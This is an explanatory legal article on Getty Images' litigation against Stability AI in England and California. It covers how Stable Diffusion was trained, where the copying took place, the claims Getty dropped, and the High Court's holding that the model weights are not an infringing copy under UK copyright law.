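# Getty Images' appeal and US lawsuit against Stability AI

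## The two lawsuits and where they stand

Getty Images, a picture library, has brought two lawsuits against Stability AI, one in England and one in California, both known as *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty says that Stability AI, a London company, used millions of its photographs without a licence to train Stable Diffusion, a program the company released that generates pictures from written descriptions. In England, Getty lost most of its case in the High Court on 4 November 2025 and appealed the copyright part. The Court of Appeal heard the appeal in the week of 9 November 2026 and will probably give judgment in late 2026 or early 2027. In California, the federal court has set a jury trial for January 2028.

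In its appeal, Getty wants the Court of Appeal to hold Stability liable for infringing its copyright in the UK, according to *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Stability lost only a smaller point about trade marks, which the law firm CMS, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, describes as limited to historic versions of the model. The trial judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, refused Stability permission to appeal on that point, according to Popple and Acton (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing.

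### The parties

Getty has been in business since 1995. It licenses photographs, video and illustrations to newspapers, advertising agencies, banks and other customers in more than 200 countries. Its websites, including iStock, offer hundreds of millions of items. Getty owns some of the pictures outright, because its own staff took them or because it bought the collection, and outside photographers license many others to it. Every picture on the websites carries a translucent grey banner with the Getty Images or iStock name as a watermark, and customers get a clean version only by taking a licence. Joanna Smith set out these facts as uncontroversial in her High Court judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025).

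Each picture also comes with a caption, often a detailed one. Programs that turn words into pictures have to learn from pictures paired with words, so a library like this is attractive to AI developers, and Getty does sell to them. Getty Images says in its *Complaint* (2025), which opened the California case, that it has licensed millions of items for AI work. It also offers its own image generators, the first of which it built with the chip maker Nvidia and launched in 2023. In June 2026 it announced a deal for OpenAI to display its content. The deal fits Getty's position in court, where it objects to use without a licence, though it might look odd for a company whose trade AI tools undercut by generating images for free, as Gould (2026) remarks in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*

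Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund executive, founded Stability in 2019. In October 2022, two months after Stable Diffusion came out, the company raised more than $100 million at a reported valuation of $1 billion. Getty points out in its complaint that the advertising group WPP, a later investor in Stability, has been a Getty customer.

The English case has six claimants: five companies in the Getty group and the company of Thomas Barwick, a photographer with about 35,000 photographs and 15,000 videos on Getty's websites. The only defendant is Stability AI Ltd. In California the only plaintiff is Getty Images (US), Inc., a New York corporation with its headquarters in Seattle. It is suing three companies: Stability AI Ltd; its Delaware parent, Stability AI, Inc., which Getty describes as a shell with no employees; and Stability AI US Services Corporation, which has employed the group's US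 staff since March 2023.

### Training and releasing Stable Diffusion

Researchers in Munich and Heidelberg, together with Patrick Esser of the company Runway, invented the method behind Stable Diffusion and published it in December 2021 under the name latent diffusion. The Munich group also released a model of its own. Stability provided computing power, letting one of the researchers, Robin Rombach, and a colleague train Stable Diffusion on a cluster of machines outside the UK that it rented from Amazon Web Services. Rombach joined Stability as head of research in the autumn after the model's release.

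The raw material was a list of links compiled by LAION, a non-profit organisation in Hamburg that builds large datasets for training AI. LAION appears from the evidence to have made the list by filtering a public archive of the web for images and their alt text, the hidden description that a web page carries for each picture. It released the resulting dataset, LAION-5B, in March 2022. The dataset contains 5.85 billion pairs of a web address and a caption, but no pictures. Getty's pages suited this kind of collection because each has an address for the picture and a tag containing its caption. Getty says it has found more than 12 million links to its own images in LAION's datasets.

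LAION-5B links to images, so developers must download them to train a model. By Stability's own account, as the High Court of Justice recorded it, the training process downloaded each image in the chosen part of the dataset, stored it on Amazon's servers, and then made temporary copies in the memory of the graphics chips used for training. Getty's copyright case in both countries rests on this copying. Stability accepts that at least some of the images came from Getty's websites. It does not accept that the dataset shows how many, because developers filter the links before each training run and may not use every linked image. Getty alleges at least 12 million copies but relies on much smaller samples to prove its case. In England, Stability agreed not to contest that 17 named works were used to train several versions of the model. In California, Getty has listed 25,647 images, all with registered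 copyrights.

In training, software compresses each picture into a smaller numerical form and adds random noise. The model then predicts the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that determine its output, which start out random, so the first predictions are useless. After each small batch of pictures, the training procedure calculates which slight change to the weights would have improved the predictions and makes that change. It repeats this until it has gone through the whole set, perhaps several times. A single picture changes the weights very little, because the other pictures in its batch also influence each change. The most consistent changes are those that improve predictions for many pictures.

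To generate an image, the finished model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's text prompt. It does this without access to the training pictures. The experts on both sides agreed that the weights do not directly store the pixels of the training images. Professor Brox, one of the experts, noted that LAION-5B takes up around 220 terabytes once its pictures are downloaded, while the weights of the first versions fit in a file of 3.44 gigabytes, some 64,000 times smaller. The weights therefore cannot hold all the pictures, but they could hold a few, as models' weights sometimes do.

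Stability announced the public release on 22 August 2022. Users could download the code and weights from GitHub and Hugging Face and run the model on their own computers, or they could type prompts into DreamStudio, a web service that ran the model on Stability's machines outside the UK. By October, Mostaque claimed more than 1.5 million DreamStudio users and 170 million images, and Stability counted over 200,000 downloads. Version 2.0, trained from scratch on a new selection of links, followed in November 2022, and the larger XL series in 2023. Stability has never published the weights for version 1.6, so people can apparently use it only as a service. The difference between downloading the model and using it online matters for the English copyright claim, because a download brings the weights into the UK and using DreamStudio does not.

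### Why Getty's watermark turned up

Soon after the release, some users found a smeared Getty Images or iStock watermark across the pictures they had generated. In December 2022, one user who had asked version 2.1 for a Japanese temple garden complained on Hugging Face that half the results had a mark very similar to Getty's grey watermark.

The experts did not disagree that the banner appeared because the model had trained on images showing it. A well-trained model mostly learns what large numbers of pictures have in common, but it can also memorise something from its training closely enough to reproduce it, usually because of repetition. The experts cited one study that found memorisation of images with between 200 and 3,000 duplicates in the training data. If Stable Diffusion had trained on a single watermarked photograph that many times, it would have memorised the whole photograph, including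 the banner. It probably trained instead on many different photographs with the same banner and different captions, so it learned the banner separately from any one photograph and could reproduce it on newly generated images.

The developers tried to prevent this in version 1.2 by continuing the training on a set that excluded every picture estimated to have more than a 50% chance of carrying a watermark. There is no sign that anyone filtered out watermarked pictures for version 1.1. Some watermarked pictures still got through the filter, and when asked about it in court, Brox said that "it seems we still cannot build filters that are 100% correct".

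A Getty watermark in a generated image is good evidence that Getty's pictures were in the training set, which Stability admits. It proves much less about any particular photograph. Joanna Smith noted in the High Court judgment that she had seen no evidence of the model memorising any of the copyright works in the case. The watermarks are also the basis of the trade mark claims.

### Copying abroad and importing the result

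Copyright is territorial, so the owner of a photograph has a separate right in each country, and UK law gives a remedy only for copying done in the UK. During the trial in England, Getty accepted that it had no evidence of any training there and dropped its claim over the training. The trial therefore ended without a ruling on whether training on unlicensed works infringes copyright. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that companies can avoid UK copyright law by training their models abroad.

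For the act of training, that seems right. But UK law also has rules about imported goods that were made abroad, and Getty turned to those. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 (CDPA), the UK copyright statute, distinguishes primary from secondary infringement. Primary infringement means doing something only the copyright owner may do, such as copying the work, without permission, whether or not the infringer knew the work was protected. Secondary infringement covers what the law firm Slaughter and May calls "downstream dealings" in *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of gen AI*. These include importing an infringing copy, possessing it in the course of business, and selling or distributing it. People who do these things are liable only if they knew, or had reason to believe, that the copy was infringing.

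Suppose a factory abroad presses copies of an album without permission from the owner of the UK rights, and a wholesaler imports them into the UK. The factory has not infringed UK copyright, because it made the copies in another country, and the wholesaler has not copied anything. But under section 27(3) of the CDPA, an imported disc is an infringing copy if pressing it in the UK would have infringed copyright. These discs meet that test, so the wholesaler is liable if it knew or had reason to believe that they were pirated. A tourist who brings one home to listen to is not liable, because the rule on importing excludes private and domestic use.

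Getty argues that the model weights are like the disc because Stability made them abroad by a process that involved copying Getty's photographs, the same process would have infringed in the UK, and people in the UK then downloaded the weights. The comparison is strained because the weights are data sent over the internet rather than a physical object, and because Getty accepts that they contain no copy of any of its photographs, whereas a pirated CD contains the album. The High Court held that it did not matter that the weights are intangible, but that something which has never contained a copy of a work is not an infringing copy of it. Getty is appealing the second holding.

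In the United States, Getty doesn't need to rely on an argument about imports if it can show that the copying happened there. Its complaint alleges that the copying took place in northern California, so the claim in that court is about the copying itself. Getty first sued in Delaware, where Stability asked the court, among other things, to move the case to California. Before the judge ruled on that request, Getty ended the Delaware case by withdrawing it and filed a new suit in California the same day.

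### Dates

- **16 January 2023:** Getty issues its claim in the High Court in London.
- **February 2023:** Getty sues in federal court in Delaware.
- **9–30 June 2025:** Joanna Smith hears the English trial.
- **14 August 2025:** Getty drops the Delaware suit and files in the Northern District of California.
- **4 November 2025:** Joanna Smith gives judgment in England.
- **16 December 2025:** She gives Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement; the transcript is the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025).
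- **23 April 2026:** The California court rules on Stability's motion to dismiss, a request to end claims that would fail even if the facts alleged were true.
- **Week of 9 November 2026:** The Court of Appeal hears Getty's appeal.

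## Where the training took place, and which claims Getty could bring

A copyright owner whose pictures were used to train an AI model has to choose where to sue based on what it is suing over. A claim about copying falls under the law of the country where the copying happened, while a claim about importing the model, or about the images it generates, can be brought where the users are. At the outset, only the developer knows where its machines and engineers were during training. Getty sued first in London and 18 days later in Delaware, and alleged copying in both countries.

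### The English claims

Getty began in England with five claims and dropped three of them during the trial.

| Claim | What Getty alleged | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Training and development | Stability copied Getty's pictures onto computers in the UK while making Stable Diffusion | Getty dropped it |
| Outputs | Some generated images reproduce Getty's pictures | Getty dropped it |
| Database right | Stability extracted a substantial part of Getty's database | Getty dropped it |
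| Secondary infringement | Stability imported or dealt in a model that is an infringing copy | Getty lost and has appealed |
| Trade marks and passing off | Some generated images carry Getty's watermarks and mislead people about their origin | Getty won a small part of the trade mark claim |

The database right is separate from copyright and covers a database as a whole. Anyone who extracts a substantial part of the contents without permission infringes it. Getty's database holds its pictures with their captions, keywords and other details, so Getty argued that the same downloading infringed both rights. In 2023 Getty also asked to add a complaint about a feature that lets users start from a picture instead of a written description. Getty said the feature could produce "essentially identical copies of copyright works".

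### Stability tries to end the training claim

On 28 July 2023, before filing a defence, Stability asked the High Court for summary judgment on the training claim. An English court can grant this without a trial if the claimant has no real prospect of winning. Only one paragraph of Getty's written case connected the training to the UK, and it described no particular act of copying. Getty said that many of Stability's developers lived and worked in the UK, and asked the court to infer that somebody had downloaded the pictures there.

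Stability replied with evidence from Mostaque, who said the company had done all its work on Stable Diffusion on a cluster of Amazon computers in the United States, and that nobody employed in the UK had ever worked on training or developing it. Peter O'Donoghue, the chief financial officer, checked the Amazon bills and found that the processing services used for training were all in American regions. The London office, in Notting Hill, had ordinary laptops and none of the racks of graphics chips that training needs.

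Joanna Smith refused the application on 1 December 2023, in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2023). She said that at a trial, evidence like this "would (on its face) provide strong support" for finding that no training or development had happened in the UK. But she had to consider whether Getty might be able to refute it after seeing Stability's documents, and several questions remained unresolved.

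The most damaging evidence came from Mostaque's own interviews. In August 2022, answering questions about Stable Diffusion, he talked of bringing programmers out of Russia and Ukraine and fast-tracking their residency in the UK. In December he said he "literally took Ukrainian developers" and brought them to the UK. He mentioned none of this in his witness statements. To check whether UK staff worked on the model, he had his human resources team, and later his lawyers, ask them or their managers, but he didn't say what the answers were. He dated the start of the work to late May 2022, three months before the release. Getty's expert, Professor Hany Farid, thought software of this type was likely to take nine months or more.

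The Amazon bills also listed some data transfers involving London. O'Donoghue was confident that they were unrelated to training but had not found out what they were. Farid pointed out that the transfers were large enough to contain a great many images.

Stability also argued that Getty was contradicting itself by telling the Delaware court that the training took place in the United States and the London court that it took place in the UK (Headdon and Hulstein, 2024, *Getty Images UK claims against Stability AI to proceed to full trial*). The judge saw no contradiction, because a company can train a model in one country while downloading some of the pictures for it in another.

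Getty had not found a single UK download by this stage. It had won the chance to look for one.

### The photographers who were not in court

Getty told the court that more than 50,000 photographers and other contributors probably own copyright in works that it holds on exclusive licence. Under the CDPA, the owner and the exclusive licensee can each sue over the same infringement, so a defendant could face a second lawsuit from the owner after the first ends. To deal with this risk, Getty had Thomas Barwick's company sue as the representative of all the owners.

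Stability objected, and on 14 January 2025 the High Court of Justice ruled in its favour on that point in *Getty Images and others -v- Stability AI* (2025). The problem was Getty's definition of the group. As CMS explain, an owner belonged to it only if Stability had infringed that owner's copyright, which was one of the main things the trial had to decide, so nobody could have listed the members until the case was over.

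Getty's fallback was to continue without making the owners parties. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judge wanted a practical way to avoid adding 50,000 claimants and criticised Stability for not raising the problem sooner. But she would not let Getty go ahead until Stability had some protection against later claims by the owners. She suggested that a promise from Getty to cover Stability's losses would be enough. Cooley's *Class Dismissed* recounts that Getty had not offered this promise at the hearing but gave it soon afterwards, and the court then let the claim continue. The parties picked 14 sample licence agreements to represent the rest.

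So the ruling cost Getty very little. The next one, on 1 May 2025, did far more damage.

### Getty's late case on development in the UK

Stability gave Getty about 9,000 documents, totalling 78,000 pages, in redacted form in November 2024 and in full in mid-January 2025. Getty, which had lacked these documents in 2023, served a 28-page statement on 4 April detailing its case on training and development. The trial was due on 9 June.

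In a footnote, Getty now distinguished "Final Training", the runs that produced the released models, from the development work around them, and accepted that Final Training had not taken place in the UK. Its remaining argument was about development, mostly by Stability's DeepFloyd team, three of whose four members lived and worked in the UK. Getty said the team had built filters for sorting images and LAION-A, a selection of LAION's links later used to train some versions of Stable Diffusion. It argued that to test the filters, the team must have made small trial datasets and looked at the images on their own computers. Getty's case was that either the team members saved the images there, or the notebook software they used to run code and view the results saved them automatically. Any such copy would have been made in the UK.

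It is a plausible account of how engineers work, but Getty had little to support it and raised it very late. In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge, Joanna Smith, called the existing case on training "little more than a placeholder". That was acceptable before Getty saw the documents, but afterwards Getty had to say what it thought Stability had done, in time for Stability to respond. Getty argued that the new statement was a voluntary document meant to be helpful, and that it could have made all the same points in its speeches at trial. The judge disagreed, saying that a party that promises details later does not get a "get out of jail free" card to run whatever case it likes.

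The judge let Getty keep the sections on which datasets had gone into which models, after some cuts. She refused the DeepFloyd section. Answering it within 27 working days would have meant going back to witnesses, searching for documents about notebook software and perhaps finding a new expert, and neither side wanted to postpone the trial. No document mentioned trial datasets, and she thought it fanciful to suppose that they had existed but not turned up in searches that used the word "dataset".

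She also refused a set of allegations about other staff in the UK, some of which were clearly weak. For one, Getty relied on a document saying that two employees had been hired to "curate data", but they had been working on datasets that belonged to Stability's paying clients and had no connection to LAION.

The ruling did not end the training claim. Getty could still question Stability's witnesses about the documents and ask to amend its case if the questioning produced useful evidence. But it now had to prove copying in the UK largely through those witnesses.

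### The evidence at trial

Two of those witnesses, Mikhail Konstantinov and Daria Bakshandaeva, were on the DeepFloyd team. In their written statements, both had denied working on Stable Diffusion or downloading any pictures from LAION's datasets. The judge found Konstantinov overly careful in his answers and "not a candid witness", but had no such complaint about Bakshandaeva. Another employee had searched for laptops available to Stability in the UK and agreed under questioning that his method was flawed. Cedric Wagrez, the head of data strategy, had joined only in October 2023 and knew little about the datasets behind the earlier models.

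Stability withdrew Richard Vencu, the witness who probably knew most about the machines used for training, the day before he was due to give evidence. He had worked on Stability's training infrastructure from February 2022 to September 2024, and Stability's expert had relied on one of his two statements. Stability's solicitors later explained that he could speak only about computing resources, and that Getty had already given up its claim over Final Training in the UK. Vencu had also worked for LAION before joining Stability, and the solicitors were concerned that Getty might question him about child sexual abuse material in LAION's dataset and that he might need his own lawyer before testifying.

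Getty also suggested that the court should hold the absence of Mostaque and Tom Mason, the chief technical officer, against Stability. The judge declined. Getty itself said their evidence would have concerned the training claim, which it had abandoned, and nobody had tried to find out whether they were available.

None of this proved that copying took place in the UK. In her High Court trial judgment, Joanna Smith stated that the Amazon cluster was outside the UK, but she did not find that all the training had taken place on it. Stability had always said that all the training took place there but had not asked for a formal declaration, and once Getty dropped the claim, the court did not have to decide the question. No English court has therefore ruled on where Stable Diffusion was trained.

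There was also a question about who had trained the model, because the Munich researchers, known as CompVis, had done the work on versions 1.1 to 1.4. Internal messages from 2022 showed Stability's staff discussing the work with them, but the judge found only that Stability had been involved and had assisted, which does not make a company directly liable for infringement under English law. Getty could have argued that Stability was jointly liable with the researchers, but it had expressly given up that argument in March 2025.

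### Why Getty dropped three claims

Getty dropped the training claim because it lacked evidence. In a letter of 20 June 2025, towards the end of the second week of the trial, it said that its decision "reflects the impact of oral evidence". That fits with the judge's exclusion of Getty's detailed case in May, after which Getty needed an admission from a witness and evidently did not get one.

The outputs claim ended for a different reason. Getty had presented examples of generated images that it said infringed its copyright, along with the prompts that produced them, and Stability blocked those prompts. Getty thought this gave it most of what a court would have ordered, so it saw little point in continuing. That may be right for the services Stability runs itself, but a block probably would not affect people who had already downloaded the model. Getty also gave up the chance of a ruling on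 whether an image generated by Stable Diffusion can infringe the copyright in a photograph used to train it.

The database claim depended on the other two and went with them.

### What the final order says

After judgment the parties disagreed about whether the court should dismiss these claims or treat Getty as having discontinued them. In England, a claimant who discontinues after the other side has filed a defence can ask the court for permission to sue again on the same facts, whereas a dismissal normally ends the matter between the parties.

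In the High Court of Justice's ruling of 16 December 2025, Joanna Smith chose to dismiss the claims, noting that Getty had pushed them "all the way to closing submissions, at vast expense" and had made Stability's witnesses undergo substantial questioning on them. Getty's barrister, Joshua Marshall, was worried about how people might use the dismissal later, so she said the order should include words to the effect that the claims "were fought all the way to closing submissions and then abandoned". She wanted nobody to be able to suggest, "whether in the UK or elsewhere", that the court had decided them.

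Getty probably cannot revive these claims. The added words explain the dismissal but do not reverse it, and Getty's permission to appeal covers only secondary infringement. The order should not stop a different copyright owner from suing over training in the UK, or Getty from suing over another model trained there. It also makes it difficult for Stability to tell the Californian court that an English judge rejected the training claim on its merits.

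### Two and a half years in Delaware

Location was also a problem in the American case, at first because of where the defendants were based. Getty sued in Delaware because Stability's parent company is incorporated there. But the parent has no staff, and the London subsidiary runs the business. Getty left the subsidiary out of its first complaint and added it on 29 March 2023, after Stability's lawyers said they would ask the court to dismiss the case over the omission.

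An American court needs personal jurisdiction over a defendant, meaning power based on the defendant's connections with the place where the court sits. Stability AI's *Defendants' Opening Brief in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss or Transfer* (2023) argued that the London company had no office or staff in Delaware and had trained nothing there. It also argued that the case could not fairly continue without the London company, so the court should dismiss the claims against its parent as well. Getty answered that the two companies were a single enterprise, so the parent's presence in Delaware counted for both. Stability replied that Getty had shown only shared ownership and senior managers, which almost any parent and subsidiary have.

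As an alternative, Stability asked the court to send the case to the Northern District of California. Three plaintiffs had sued Stability there over the same training on 13 January 2023, on behalf of copyright owners generally. Stability accepted that court's jurisdiction over both companies and pointed out that more than a fifth of its American workforce lived in California.

The court allowed Getty to gather evidence about the companies' connections, which took about a year. Getty filed a new complaint in July 2024, and Stability renewed its motions. Getty still opposed the move, arguing that the lawsuit had no connection to California, according to Law360's *AI Copyright Suit Should Stay In Delaware, Getty Images Argues* (2024). Both sides finished their written arguments that August, and almost nothing happened in the case for the next year.

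On 14 August 2025, six weeks after the English trial ended, Getty withdrew the Delaware case and filed in California. It did not need a judge's permission, because Stability had filed neither an answer nor a motion for summary judgment. Getty withdrew without prejudice, which left it free to sue again. It told the Delaware court that it wanted to proceed "without further delay". IP/DE (2025), a blog about Delaware litigation, doubted that starting again would be any faster. Getty seems to have been right, at least about the preliminary stage. The California court ruled on the motion to dismiss in a little over eight months, while the Delaware court had not ruled on jurisdiction in two and a half years.

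### Copying on American soil

In its California complaint, Getty Images says that the training took place in the United States, and in the Northern District in particular. It says Stability rented American computing power, stored training data in the country and had staff there who took part in the copying. Getty alleges much of this "upon information and belief", the usual American phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove.

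Some of Getty's best material comes from Stability's attempt to move the case out of Delaware. To show that the case belonged in California, Stability told the court that it had spent more than $3.75 million with Californian suppliers and that some people working for it there were involved in developing Stable Diffusion. It named two machine learning engineers. Getty now quotes all of this, though a year earlier it argued that the case had no connection to California.

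Stability's defence in London also helps Getty in the US case. To defeat the English training claim, Mostaque and O'Donoghue said that the computers used for training were in the United States, so Stability would find it awkward to tell an American jury otherwise. Getty doesn't have to show that the computers were in California, because US copyright law covers the whole country.

Copyright is territorial in the United States too, so the developers' location in Europe could still complicate Getty's American claim. Rombach, who led the work on the first versions, lived in Germany, and most of the DeepFloyd team were in the UK. If they saved pictures on their own computers while preparing the datasets, those copies probably fall outside the claim. The large-scale copying is different, because when an engineer in Munich instructs a server in the United States to download a photograph, the copy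 is made on the server. Stability has not yet tested this point in California because it did not seek to dismiss the copyright claim, as Loeb & Loeb's *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Ltd* (2026) notes.

Getty may find it harder to show who did the copying. It alleges that Stability's own personnel followed LAION's links and downloaded the pictures. For the first versions, Stability can answer that the CompVis researchers did the downloading and that it only supplied the computers, much as it said in London. That answer is weaker for version 2.0, which Stability released under its own name after Rombach had joined the company.

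## Why the High Court held that Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy

After Getty dropped its training claim in London, its remaining copyright case depended on persuading the court that the weights of the finished model, Stable Diffusion, are an "infringing copy" of its photographs. Getty no longer had to show that someone had copied a photograph in the UK, but it accepted that the weights do not contain its photographs. The judge, Joanna Smith, held that the weights are not an infringing copy. In the High Court's ruling on permission to appeal, she noted that no court had considered the question for an AI model before.

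Getty won most of the other points in this part of the case. The judge accepted that data can count as an article, that people had imported the model by downloading it, and that Stability knew enough to be liable. But the claim failed because the model was not an infringing copy.

### What Getty had to prove

Section 22 of the CDPA covers importing an infringing copy, and section 23 covers later dealings such as selling or distributing one. Under either section, Getty had to prove that the weights are an article and an infringing copy, and that Stability knew or had reason to believe that they were an infringing copy. Getty alleged that Stability imported the weights through downloads in the UK and distributed them through Hugging Face.

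Section 27 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* defines "infringing copy". Under section 27(2), an article is an infringing copy if making it infringed copyright. Only UK copyright counts, so section 27(2) does not cover articles made abroad. Under section 27(3), an article is also an infringing copy if someone has imported it into the UK, or proposes to, and "its making" would have infringed the copyright in the work had it taken place in the UK.

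Under the second condition, the court considers whether making the article in the UK, in the same way it was actually made, would have infringed copyright. It doesn't matter whether making it was lawful in the country where it was made.

Both sides agreed that training Stable Diffusion involved storing copies of Getty's photographs, and under section 17, storing a work electronically counts as copying it. If Stability's rented computers had been in the UK, storing the photographs on them without permission would have infringed copyright. But the word "its" in section 27 means that the infringement has to lie in making the article Getty complains about, which is the model's weights. The parties disagreed about whether storing photographs on a server is also part of making the weights, in the sense that section 27 requires.

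### Whether data can be an article

Getty first had to show that an "article" can be intangible. If an article must be a physical object, a downloaded file is not one, and the claim fails regardless of what went into the file. According to D Young & Co's *UK High Court AI technology infringement challenges*, the judge saw good policy reasons at the summary judgment stage in 2023 why the word might cover intangible things, but left the point for full argument at trial.

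The CDPA does not define "article". Stability argued that none of the examples in *Stroud's Judicial Dictionary*, which records how statutes and courts have used particular terms, covered abstract information. It also argued that the verbs in sections 22 and 23 suit physical goods. For importing, it cited a case about shoes in which the judge described the goods as being "physically received in this country". For possession, it cited cases in which courts had refused to treat information as something a person can possess. Getty replied that people speak of newspaper articles and the articles of a constitution.

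In the High Court's trial judgment, Joanna Smith said that "article" on its own means little more than "thing", so its meaning depends on the context, which here is the phrase "infringing copy". She therefore looked at what forms a copy can take. Under section 17, copying a photograph means reproducing it "in any material form", which includes "storing the work in any medium by electronic means". An electronic file can therefore be a copy. She saw no sign that Parliament wanted to protect authors when someone makes such a file but not when someone else deals in it.

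Stability could point out that in 1988, electronic copies were stored on physical objects such as floppy disks and magnetic tape. But the judge relied on the principle that a statute is "always speaking", which means that courts apply its words to later inventions unless Parliament clearly tied them to the conditions of its own time. Lord Wilberforce set out a test in 1981, which asks whether the new facts are of the same kind as those Parliament was legislating for. The judge thought that modern cloud storage met this test, and that applying the Act to it served the Act's purpose of protecting copyright owners.

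She described the cloud as having "no physical instantiation", which is not quite right, because the files are on disks in a data centre. But her conclusion doesn't depend on that description. When someone in Leeds downloads a model from abroad, only data crosses the border, because the disk in the data centre stays where it is and the disk in Leeds was already there. So if articles have to be physical, no download is ever an import.

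The precedents Stability cited did not change the judge's mind. The remark about physical receipt was tied to the facts of a case about shoes, and the judges in the possession cases were not interpreting the CDPA.

The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from section 56. Under that section, if someone buys an electronic work with permission to copy it and later transfers it to someone else, any copy the buyer keeps counts as an infringing copy. Getty argued that this showed an electronic copy can be an infringing one. Stability replied that Parliament would not have needed a special rule if that were already so. The judge instead thought the rule was there because the buyer had permission to make the copy, and without the rule it would be unclear what happened to that permission after the transfer.

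Stability also wanted the judge to consider the parliamentary debates on sections 22 and 23. English courts do this only when a statute is ambiguous or obscure, or when its ordinary reading leads to absurdity, and she found none of those problems. She was also inclined to agree with Getty that the debates were not clear on the point, since they seemed to focus on broadcasts and cable programmes.

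This holding applies well beyond AI. On Stability's reading, someone selling pirated e-books on a disc would have been liable under sections 22 and 23, but someone selling the same books only as downloads would not.

### What Getty conceded about the weights

The expert evidence gave Getty good reason to accept that Stable Diffusion neither is nor stores a copy of its photographs. Professor Brox, whose account Getty did not challenge, said that diffusion models learn the statistics of patterns associated with the concepts in the captions. The file of weights is also far too small to hold the whole training set.

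Stable Diffusion could still hold some of its training data. The experts agreed that it can produce an image nearly identical to a training image, or one that derives partly from a training image. According to a technical primer agreed by the parties, memorisation results mainly from duplicates and from images so unusual that the network cannot easily represent them alongside the others.

If a model can reproduce a photograph, its weights arguably contain that photograph in some form. Getty did not argue this, and the judge had no evidence that the model had memorised any of the photographs in the case, so she did not have to decide whether a memorised photograph is a copy. A commentary on Mondaq contrasts the case with the German GEMA litigation for this reason.

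Getty would also have gained much less by arguing that the model had memorised its photographs. It would have needed evidence for each photograph, and the argument would probably have covered very few of them. An argument based on how Stability made the model could cover every Getty photograph used in training, even if the model retained no trace of it.

### Getty's argument from "its making"

Getty argued that section 27 is about how an article came into being. Neither section 27(2) nor section 27(3) expressly requires the article to contain the work or resemble it. Since section 27(1) requires "infringing copy" to be construed in accordance with the section, Getty argued that there was little room to look elsewhere in the Act for the phrase's meaning.

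On that reading, Getty argued, Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making its weights involved acts that infringed copyright, or would have if done in the UK. Stability could not train the weights without copying the pictures. Some of the copies were only temporary, but under section 17(6), copying includes making copies that are "transient or are incidental to some other use of the work".

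Getty's barrister, Lindsay Lane, also argued from the purpose of the law, saying that without such a rule, companies could do their copying abroad and import the benefits into the UK.

Stability called this reading "exorbitant" and said the model had "never had the slightest acquaintance with a UK Copyright Work". It argued that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that the weights were not one because they held none of the visual information in the photographs.

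### Sony's memory chip

Both sides relied on *Kabushiki Kaisha Sony Computer Entertainment Inc v Ball & Ors* (2004), a High Court decision usually known as *Sony v Ball*. Sony sued people involved in making and selling the Messiah 2, a chip that let a PlayStation 2 play pirated games and games meant for other regions. Under the law that applied before October 2003, one of the sellers, Gaynor David Ball, was liable only if he knew or had reason to believe that people would use the chip to make infringing copies.

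The Messiah 2 did not copy discs. But when a console plays a game, it copies data from the disc into its random access memory (RAM), where the data stays for a small fraction of a second. Sony argued that the RAM chip was an infringing copy while it held the data.

Ball's barrister accepted that a chip which stored the game permanently would be an infringing copy, and so would an erasable chip that someone wiped after a second or two. He argued that the data in RAM was too short-lived, but he could not say how long it would have to last. Mr Justice Laddie rejected the argument. He said that a RAM chip is always an article, but "it is only an infringing article for a short ...". In *Higgs*, a later criminal appeal, the judges agreed that loading copyright material into RAM needs the owner's permission.

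Chips that Ball sold for use abroad could not give rise to infringing copies under either part of section 27. The copies would be made in consoles outside the UK, and nobody suggested that those consoles would be brought into the UK. Ball's barrister said that about 90% of the chips went to foreign customers, and Laddie assumed this was true for the purposes of the hearing.

Getty relied on a different part of Laddie's reasoning, that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made" and that "retention as a copy is no part of the definition". Getty argued that its case was stronger than Sony's because the RAM chip had existed before the game data reached it, whereas Stability was copying the photographs while making the model. On Getty's argument, the model was an infringing copy from the moment it existed.

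### Why the judge rejected it

Joanna Smith began her analysis of the phrase "infringing copy" with a High Court pensions case, *G4S Plc v G4S Trustees Ltd* (2018). The employees' pension scheme no longer gave them credit for further years of work, but their pensions still rose with their salaries. Mr Justice Nugee had to decide whether they were still in "pensionable service", a phrase that the Pensions Act 1995 defines. He said that the ordinary meaning of a defined phrase can help a court understand the definition, because the phrase "is seldom an arbitrary label". He thought that in a scheme of this type the phrase meant service that earns more pension, and these employees had stopped earning it.

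She held that this reasoning applied directly. Parliament had chosen the word "copy", and section 17 explains what copying is. An infringing copy must therefore be a copy, meaning a reproduction of the work in some material form, which can be electronic.

The pensions case gives Stability only limited support. Nugee thought the definition and the ordinary meaning were similar anyway, and he accepted that the definition covered some people who were not building up a pension, such as members whose only benefit was a payment on death. In Getty's case the ordinary meaning had a much larger effect, because it added a condition that is not in the wording of section 27(2) or (3).

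Section 27(6) of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* gives some support for that condition. It lists other copies that count as infringing, including recordings of folk songs and photographs of broadcasts, and each entry concerns a copy of a work. The judge said only that the subsection did not help Getty.

She also thought that *Sony v Ball* favoured Stability. A chip becomes an infringing copy when the work goes into it and stops being one when the work is no longer there. Laddie had said that the chip need not keep the copy, but it must have contained one to begin with. Stability accepted this and had only ever argued that an article must have contained the work at some point.

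The remaining disagreement was narrow. It concerned whether an article is an infringing copy if someone used infringing copies to make it but it never contained one. The judge held that it isn't. Training alters the model's weights, but she found that after training "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" and that it never had. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy as soon as it was made, which she called "entirely misconceived". It made no difference that the copying happened while the model was being made.

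The judge also reasoned that training determines the values of the model's weights, while recording those values is a separate act. On Getty's argument, the record is what enters the UK, so she held that only producing the record could count as making the article. Saving a file of numbers does not copy a photograph. This reasoning may be a more serious obstacle for Getty than her reading of the word "copy", because it would defeat the claim even if an article could be an "infringing copy" without being a copy.

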